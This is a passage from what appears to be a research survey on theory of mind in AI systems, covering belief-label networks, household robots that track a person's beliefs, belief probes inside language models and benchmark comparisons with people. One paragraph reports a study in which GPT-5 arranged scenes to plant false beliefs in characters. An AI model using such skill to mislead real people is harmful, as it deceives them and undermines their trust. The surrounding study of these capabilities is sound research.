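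The paper's summary says that a belief edit lowers the probability "in a complex way". Less than half of the lost probability went to the other places in the category, because the network redistributes it using preferences and the path instead of the simulator's rule. The edit also marked those places open, but most already were, so this changed little. For familiar pedestrians, the drop in probability shrank from 2.0 points with a quarter of the path visible to 1.0 with three quarters, but for new pedestrians it stayed between 2.3 and 2.6. When Doering and colleagues averaged the results for each pedestrian, so that repeated walks didn't count as independent evidence, the drop with half the path visible was clearly significant only for new pedestrians.

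The effects are probably small because the belief estimates are poor. If the pedestrian actually believes that many of the places marked "closed" during training are open, the network predicts better by giving those marks little weight. The edit also creates a situation that the simulator never produces, in which someone is halfway to a place she believes is closed. Her path still points to that place, so the network has to combine conflicting evidence from the path and the edited belief.

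Doering and colleagues also ran a harder test, comparing the edited prediction with what the pedestrian would do. The simulator gave her the edited beliefs and drew a new destination. After belief edits, this matched the destination the network rated most likely in only 6–9% of cases. An observer who knew her category and guessed among the three remaining places would be right a third of the time. After preference edits, the match rate was 9–22%. In this test, with the usual small number of false beliefs, marking the original destination as closed even raised its predicted probability slightly.

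With the bottleneck, researchers can still edit the network's belief estimates and check whether its predicted destination changes as it should. The network with labels but no bottleneck estimates beliefs about equally well, but editing its estimates could not change its predictions. In the bottleneck network, the effect was usually in the right direction but far too small, which fits the earlier finding that removing the belief component hardly changes accuracy.

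### What the simulator still provides

The network belongs under explicit belief learning because it learns to estimate beliefs from belief labels. Its designers fixed the 24 places and limited beliefs to whether each one is open. Beliefs also stay the same throughout a walk, and the simulation doesn't model how a pedestrian came to think that a place was closed. If the woman in the kitchen stopped using a cupboard, a similar network might infer that she thinks it is locked. But it could not infer from her absence that she had missed the mug being moved.

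An earlier model from the same group, *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), shows why the labels matter. It had three layers named after beliefs, desires and intentions, but no labels for any of them. It predicted destinations on a campus map of 3,185 points much better than ToMnet, and better with all three layers than with one or two. But the simulated pedestrians had only preferences and took the shortest routes, so there were no differing beliefs for the first layer to represent. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that the layers have no explicit connection to actual mental states.

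*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* tries to connect people's actions to their beliefs without using belief labels. Its model uses data on real disaster evacuations to predict people's actions from inferred beliefs such as "my home is in danger". Without labels, a model could swap the meanings of "in danger" and "not in danger" and fit the actions equally well. To prevent this, the researchers tie each belief variable to a language model's representation of the corresponding statement. They also compare the inferred beliefs with people's own reports, which the model doesn't use in training.

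Doering and colleagues suggest looking for indirect evidence of what real pedestrians believe. If people change their routes only after a public announcement that a service has stopped, the timing of the change suggests when they learned of it. This evidence would be noisy for any one person but might work across many.

### Belief labels from people

Other researchers have asked people to label beliefs. In *Explicit Modelling of Theory of Mind for Belief Prediction* (2024), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained a network on videos of two people communicating without words. A separate part of the network processes each person's gaze and posture, and both parts also receive the scene and the positions of objects. In the best-performing version, the two parts combine their memories into a shared "common ground".

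One set of labels came from *BOSS* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2022). One participant received a task, such as circling words on a magazine cover, and had to get a partner at another table to choose a suitable object, such as a marker. Both wore headphones playing white noise and said aloud which object they had in mind whenever their answer changed. An annotator used the videos and recordings of what they said to label each frame. Duan and colleagues note that the labels can't be perfect, because people take time to react.

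The network named the right object out of 27 in 72.9% of frames, compared with 65.3% for a version without the common ground. However, it reached 73.6% with only the video and object positions, so gaze and posture did not improve its accuracy here. The researchers had blurred participants' faces for privacy, so they could not correct errors in the gaze data. The labels also record only which object someone has in mind, which may be what she wants her partner to pick or her guess at what her partner wants.

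The second set includes false beliefs. For *Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos*, by Fan, Qiu and colleagues, seven volunteers watched recordings from the room and from the participants' glasses, and marked when each participant's belief about an object appeared, changed or disappeared. At least one expert checked their work. In one video, a woman moves an apple from a backpack to behind her laptop and thinks that her partner has left, but he is watching from the door. The labels record what observers inferred, so a network trained on them learns to predict what observers would infer.

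Bortoletto and colleagues report up to 78% accuracy when a person had a false belief about an object, compared with 49% for the version without common ground. But 100 of the 103 test labels of this kind were "no change". A program that always gave that answer would score 97% on these, although it would fail on most other labels.

This network also belongs under explicit belief learning, and it shows that labels can come from real people. But beliefs are its final output, and it doesn't use them to predict what anyone will do, so editing one wouldn't change anything else it outputs.

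### A belief module written by hand

Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, avoided the need for belief labels by writing a rule for beliefs. They modelled people searching a damaged building for victims in the video game Minecraft. For each square, the model keeps a probability for each type of block. A block that the player sees gets probability 1, and the rule then makes the player gradually forget it:

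*b ← (b + 0.01) ÷ (1 + 0.01K)*

where K is the number of block types. If there were ten types, the probability would fall to about 0.92 after one step and 0.45 after ten, which is about five seconds. Everyone forgets at the same rate, and nobody checked these beliefs against what the players remembered.

A neural network then learns to use the beliefs to predict which victim or room the player will go to next. A standard path-finding program links these intentions to actions. The prediction therefore depends even more directly on the attributed beliefs than in Doering's network, which also uses the current path as evidence.

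Oguntola and colleagues used 75 recorded missions and tested the model on a fifth of them. It predicted the next destination with 73.0% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 84.0% when they trained parts of the network to represent named concepts, such as "critical victim in field of view". Some concepts recorded what the experimenters had told each player, such as what a warning beep meant. Without those concepts, accuracy fell to 69.2%, lower than the original network's.

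Oguntola and colleagues left editing the model's internal concepts to later work. The system learned only intentions, although Doering and colleagues cite it as an example of explicit training on both beliefs and intentions. It therefore belongs with the learning systems that do not learn beliefs, even though it has a belief variable that a programmer can read and change.

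## Robots and agents built on language and vision models

Oguntola and colleagues wrote their model's rule for beliefs, and Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on belief labels. Large language models, and the vision-language models that also take images and video, instead learned to predict text, much of which describes what people think. Nobody wrote their model of other minds, and most of them never trained on belief labels. A sentence in a novel saying that a mug's owner "still thought it was in the cupboard" after someone moved it works a little like a belief label, although nobody collected such sentences for that purpose.

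Classifying a robot that contains a language or vision model requires knowing which part of the robot produces the belief estimate. Designers can ask the model in words (prompting), add code that keeps the estimate outside the model, or train the model further on belief labels. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates methods that only change the prompt from those that add something else. It describes a prompting method called SimToM, in which the model first picks out the events a character knows about, then answers from those alone. It reports that models could nearly solve some standard sets of false-belief questions if the first step were perfect, which suggests that the hard part of those questions is working out what a character witnessed.

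### A robot in a rearranged house

Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a robot that follows a woman through her house and estimates where she thinks everything is. In their scenario, she leaves the house tidy, and while she is out, her children throw a party that leaves most of the objects in different places. She comes back, walks through the rooms, and then wants to cook or clean.

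The robot keeps two maps, one for itself and one for her, with a single location for each object. Both start as a map of the tidy house, which the robot receives in advance. It then repeats these steps:

1. Ready-made vision models find objects in the camera image, a depth sensor locates them, and the robot updates its own map.
2. When the woman is in view, another model estimates her pose. Head direction is unreliable across a room, so the robot assumes that she looks where her hips and shoulders face.
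3. If the robot had lost sight of her, a path-finding program fills in a possible route.
4. The robot works out which objects on its own map she could have seen along the way, and copies their locations to hers.

When an object comes into view, it replaces a remembered object of the same kind. The rule chooses which one to replace by keeping the total distance between old and new positions as small as possible. Suppose she remembers one mug in the kitchen and one in the bedroom, and now sees a mug in the hall, two metres from where she remembers the kitchen mug and five from where she remembers the bedroom mug. The rule moves the kitchen mug to the hall on her map.

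The belief estimate therefore comes from added code. The robot belongs in the "inference only" class with Devin's robot, whose designers also wrote the rules for what a partner knows. The pretrained vision models supply the facts, and a language model is used only afterwards, to choose what to tell her.

The published rules would not handle the mug test well. In the program, only walls block a person's view, so a mug in a closed dishwasher would count as seen once the person faced it. Only objects in view change a map, so if the person found the cupboard empty, the mug would stay on the map.

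### How accurate the robot was

Kolb and colleagues tested the robot in VirtualHome, a household simulator, in runs of about a minute. For each object, they measured the distance between the robot's estimate of where the woman believed it was and its location in her own simulated map. Objects of the same kind were interchangeable, so swapping two spoons caused no error.

The average error was 0.356 metres per object. It was 0.360 metres when the simulator supplied perfect information about objects, pose and route, so the vision models were not the main source of error. Leaving out the reconstructed route gave an error of 0.345 metres, so reconstructing it made no visible difference in this test. In a house where nothing had moved, the error was still just under 0.25 metres, which Kolb and colleagues attribute to the simulator.

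An average error can hide large mistakes. With 50 objects, an average of 0.356 metres (17.8 metres in total) could mean that every object is about a third of a metre out, or that 48 are exactly right and two are almost nine metres out, far enough to send someone to the wrong room.

The simulated woman also sees perfectly and updates her map with the same matching rule the robot uses. The test therefore measures how well the robot reconstructs what she saw, but not whether real people form and keep beliefs this way. Kolb and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nobody has yet collected data on what people believe about objects in a realistic home.

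They also ran the system, with the same core code, on a Stretch RE2, a one-armed wheeled robot. The robot could map objects, recognise a person and infer her beliefs, though with "substantial hardware limitations". They give no accuracy figures for these runs.

To help a person, the robot lists objects that are far from any place she would expect to find that kind of object. The language model Qwen2.5-32B then picks the ones that matter for what she wants to do. Kolb and colleagues compared several ways of making this choice across nine activities and 207 decisions.

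| How the robot chose objects | Suggestions that were relevant | Relevant objects it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, whole list at once | 56% | 86% |
| Language model, one object at a time with reasoning | 77% | 41% |
| Language model, one object at a time, yes or no | 76% | 33% |
| Smaller text classifier | 46% | 72% |
| Random choice | 8% | 50% |

They prefer the second method because they expect people to dislike wrong suggestions more than missing ones, but it leaves out 59% of the relevant objects. The result for random choice implies that only about 17 of the 207 decisions concerned a relevant object, so the differences between methods depend on a few cases.

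### Further training on annotators' beliefs

In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to state beliefs and act on them. They created 590 scenes in two household simulators. In 390 of them, a robot has to correct a false belief, and in the other 200 it has to infer an unstated goal, such as a wheelchair user's wish to get past an obstacle.

In one scene, Alice puts an apple on a table and leaves. David moves it to the refrigerator, and Alice comes back and walks around. After watching the video, the model must write what happened, what the robot and Alice believe, what the robot wants and intends, what it decides, and a list of actions such as *open(fridge)*. Five annotators wrote the correct answers for all these parts, so the belief labels are sentences about what the annotators thought an animated character believed.

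Training started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model, and had two stages. The model first learned to reproduce the annotators' answers. It then produced eight answers at a time, and reinforcement learning favoured those that scored above the group's average. The main part of the score, called Mind-Reward, is

*R = 0.2 R₁ + 0.3 R₂ + 0.5 R_L*

Another language model first turns each answer into a sequence of short items, each marked as the human's or the robot's. R₁ measures how many single items match the annotators' sequence, R₂ how many neighbouring pairs match, and R_L the length of the longest series of items that appears in the same order in both sequences. Suppose the correct sequence is to walk to the refrigerator, open it, take the apple and walk to Alice, and an answer leaves out opening the refrigerator. As shares of the correct sequence, R₁ is 3/4, R₂ is 1/3 and R_L is 3/4,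 so R is 0.625.

The table gives results for the one-fifth of scenes that Zhang and colleagues kept for testing. Each of the two belief scores comes from a different program that measures how similar an answer is to the annotators' text, on a scale up to 100.

| | Belief (BERTScore) | Belief (Sentence Transformer) | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47.65 | 61.81 | 26.26% |
| GPT-4o | 30.05 | 39.47 | 2.91% |
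| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.02 | 36.79 | 2.54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 20.27 | 28.43 | 0.22% |
| After the first stage | 43.15 | 42.48 | 10.48% |
| After both stages | 49.14 | 46.49 | 15.40% |

The trained model scores slightly higher than people on one belief measure and far lower on the other. Neither score measures how often a stated belief was right. The trained model had also learned the annotators' phrasing, which gave it an advantage over the other models.

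Writing out the steps seemed to help a model act. GPT-4o's share of correct actions was 2.91% when it wrote them out, 0.90% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 0.82% when it went straight to a decision. But the steps contain much besides beliefs. Zhang and colleagues report versions without the first stage or without the reward, but none that leaves out only the belief labels, so it is unknown how much those labels contribute.

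The trained model belongs under explicit belief learning because it learned from belief labels to state what someone else believes, although it has no belief head that outputs probabilities.

### Helping only when a false belief gets in the way

The MindPower model processes a whole video before it answers. In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) made the task live, so the robot has to decide while events unfold. For example, if David wrongly thinks the apple is on the table but is busy with something else, the robot should do nothing. It should fetch the apple only once his mistake keeps him from finding it.

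MindClaw has a belief table that lists where each object is and where each person thinks it is. At every step, a component called the Trigger chooses whether to change the table, have a model reason about someone's mental state, have a model produce an action, or do nothing. To prepare the Trigger, a language model compared successful and failed runs and summarised the differences as rules. The clearest rules were turned into ordinary code, and a language model decides the remaining cases.

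| System | Stepped in at the right time | Stayed silent when no help was needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 3.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.61% | 2.25% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05% | 94.27% | 0% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 14.36% |

The paper's summary gives 36.63% for MindClaw's timely interventions, but its table gives 35.71%, which matches MindClaw's combined score. The combined score averages the first two columns, which gives too much credit to systems that do nothing. OneThinker, a model built for reasoning about video, never stepped in and still scored 50%. The percentages suggest that about 85 episodes called for help, so MindClaw probably stepped in on time in about 30 of them and GPT-5.4 in about 9.

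Without the belief table, MindClaw completed no tasks. This is good evidence that MindClaw needs the table, but weaker evidence that every helpful robot needs one, because the Trigger's rules were written to use the table. Without those rules, MindClaw completed 3.06% of tasks, and it often failed because it hadn't recorded a person's belief.

MindClaw estimates beliefs through added code and prompting, but it also learned a set of written rules from runs that included the correct operation at each step. Some of these operations record what a person believes, so they served as belief labels. MindClaw therefore falls partly under explicit belief learning, although it learned rules instead of network weights.

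### Looking for beliefs inside a language model

A language model might also represent other people's beliefs internally, without a table or special training. Researchers look for this with *probes*, simple classifiers like the one Labash and colleagues trained on their agents' internal activity. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models' activity represented the main character's belief separately from what was actually true. Later work found that representations of reality were fairly stable, but representations of others' beliefs shifted with changes in wording that should not matter. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes can also read beliefs from models that process video.

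As with Labash's agents, a successful probe shows that the model's activity contains the information, not that the model uses it. The probe may also rely on something correlated with the belief, such as who was in the room. *CoSToM* (2026) replaces the classifier with a second copy of the language model, which receives the first copy's activity and answers a question about a belief. This raises a similar doubt, because the second copy could itself infer the belief.

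A stronger test is to change a model's internal activity. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) did this with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. In a typical text, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. The model then completes a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the cup's actual colour.

They found two separate mechanisms. The first holds a colour. When they copied this part of the activity from a text with a different colour, the answer changed to that colour. But a part they had found using questions about belief also changed answers about reality, 87–95% as strongly, so it doesn't mark a colour as someone's belief. The second mechanism acts at the question and selects which colour to report. Changing it always switched the answer between the real colour and the believed one. In one model, OLMo-2-7B,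 removing the part that selects beliefs reduced accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to 0%.

They also trained a probe on the activity at the colour words, and it distinguished perfectly between colours from the sentence about Anna's belief and colours from the one about reality. But the part of that activity that controlled the answer did not differ between the two. From the probe alone, a researcher would have concluded that the model separates belief from reality at the colour words, but the separation that affects the answer happens at the question.

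In other texts, the model had to infer a belief from what a character had seen. Two people painted a cup in different colours, and the character saw only one of them do it. Swapping which painter she saw changed the model's answer in about 99% of cases. Steele and colleagues connect this to work by Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found that a model retrieves what a character observed when it is asked about her belief. A language model may therefore work out a belief only when asked, without keeping a standing record like Devin's.

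These experiments used a few sentence patterns and one-word answers. They didn't test whether the model would use Anna's belief to predict what she does next, and Steele and colleagues take no position on whether what they found counts as a representation of belief.

### How current language models compare with people

In 2024, Bianco and colleagues judged that language models were far worse than people at theory-of-mind tasks, and there was evidence for that at the time. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Tomer Ullman tested GPT-3.5 in 2023 with a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model passed the usual version, in which a person can't see inside the bag, but when the bag was transparent, it often still said the person believed there was chocolate inside. On ToMBench, a broad set of theory-of-mind questions, people scored 85.4% and GPT-4 about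 ten points lower, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026).

The verdict no longer holds in general. In October 2026, *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues) tested current models on HopToM, a new set of questions about nested beliefs. "Where does Amy think the cake is?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" is second-order. Many older questions have a shortcut. If Amy and Ben watched the cake's last move together, that one event determines both where Ben thinks the cake is and where Amy thinks he thinks it is. In HopToM's main questions, a different event determines each layer of belief. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in an earlier test, Hi-ToM, met this standard.

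| Percentage of correct answers | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, answering directly | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, answering directly | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol, prompted to reason step by step | 94 | 58 | 52 | 42 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted to reason step by step | 93 | 59 | 56 | 49 | 41 |

The step-by-step results cover only the half of the test written as stories. With their own extended thinking switched on, four leading models averaged 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth.

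People scored 6.7% on the fourth-order questions. The comparison with models is unfair to people, who saw only three stories and could not reread them while answering. Still, it does not support the idea that current models are far below people. First-order questions, the kind in the mug test, are now mostly easy for models.

You and colleagues also had the models write a record of who saw each event and who knew about it, then used an ordinary program to work out the answer from that record. This raised the four models' average at fourth order to 70.3%, from 39.3% with step-by-step prompting. On a smaller set of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly when given correct records and 73.1% when given the models' own. The remaining mistakes came from errors the models made in turning the story into a record, much as a robot like Devin's would fail if its camera missed someone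 leaving the room.

Older question sets are less useful for measuring progress. In October 2026, *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested small, inexpensive models on nine of them. GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 70.9%, slightly below the 71.6% of a 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

### Using beliefs in order to act

Two studies published in 2026 had language models act on their estimates of others instead of answering questions. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested people and language models in two games against computer opponents. In the first, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In the second, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to more sophisticated opponents and outperformed people.

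Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models produce beliefs in others. A model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, for instance to give one character a false belief about where an object was. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than people, although changes of setting affected it more. False beliefs were harder to produce than true ones for both models and people. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are newer than any model in either study.

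*EnactToM* (2026) gives a less favourable result for teams in simulated homes, where leading models could often state what their partners knew but could not reliably use it to coordinate. GPT-5.4's 3.80% in MindHelper is hard to compare with GPT-5's 80% in Slater's study, because Slater's models received their information as text and could take as many steps as they needed, while GPT-5.4 had to follow a changing scene, choose the right moment and produce commands that the simulator could carry out. Describing each MindHelper scene in words would show how many of the failures come from misjudging beliefs and how many from misreading the scene.
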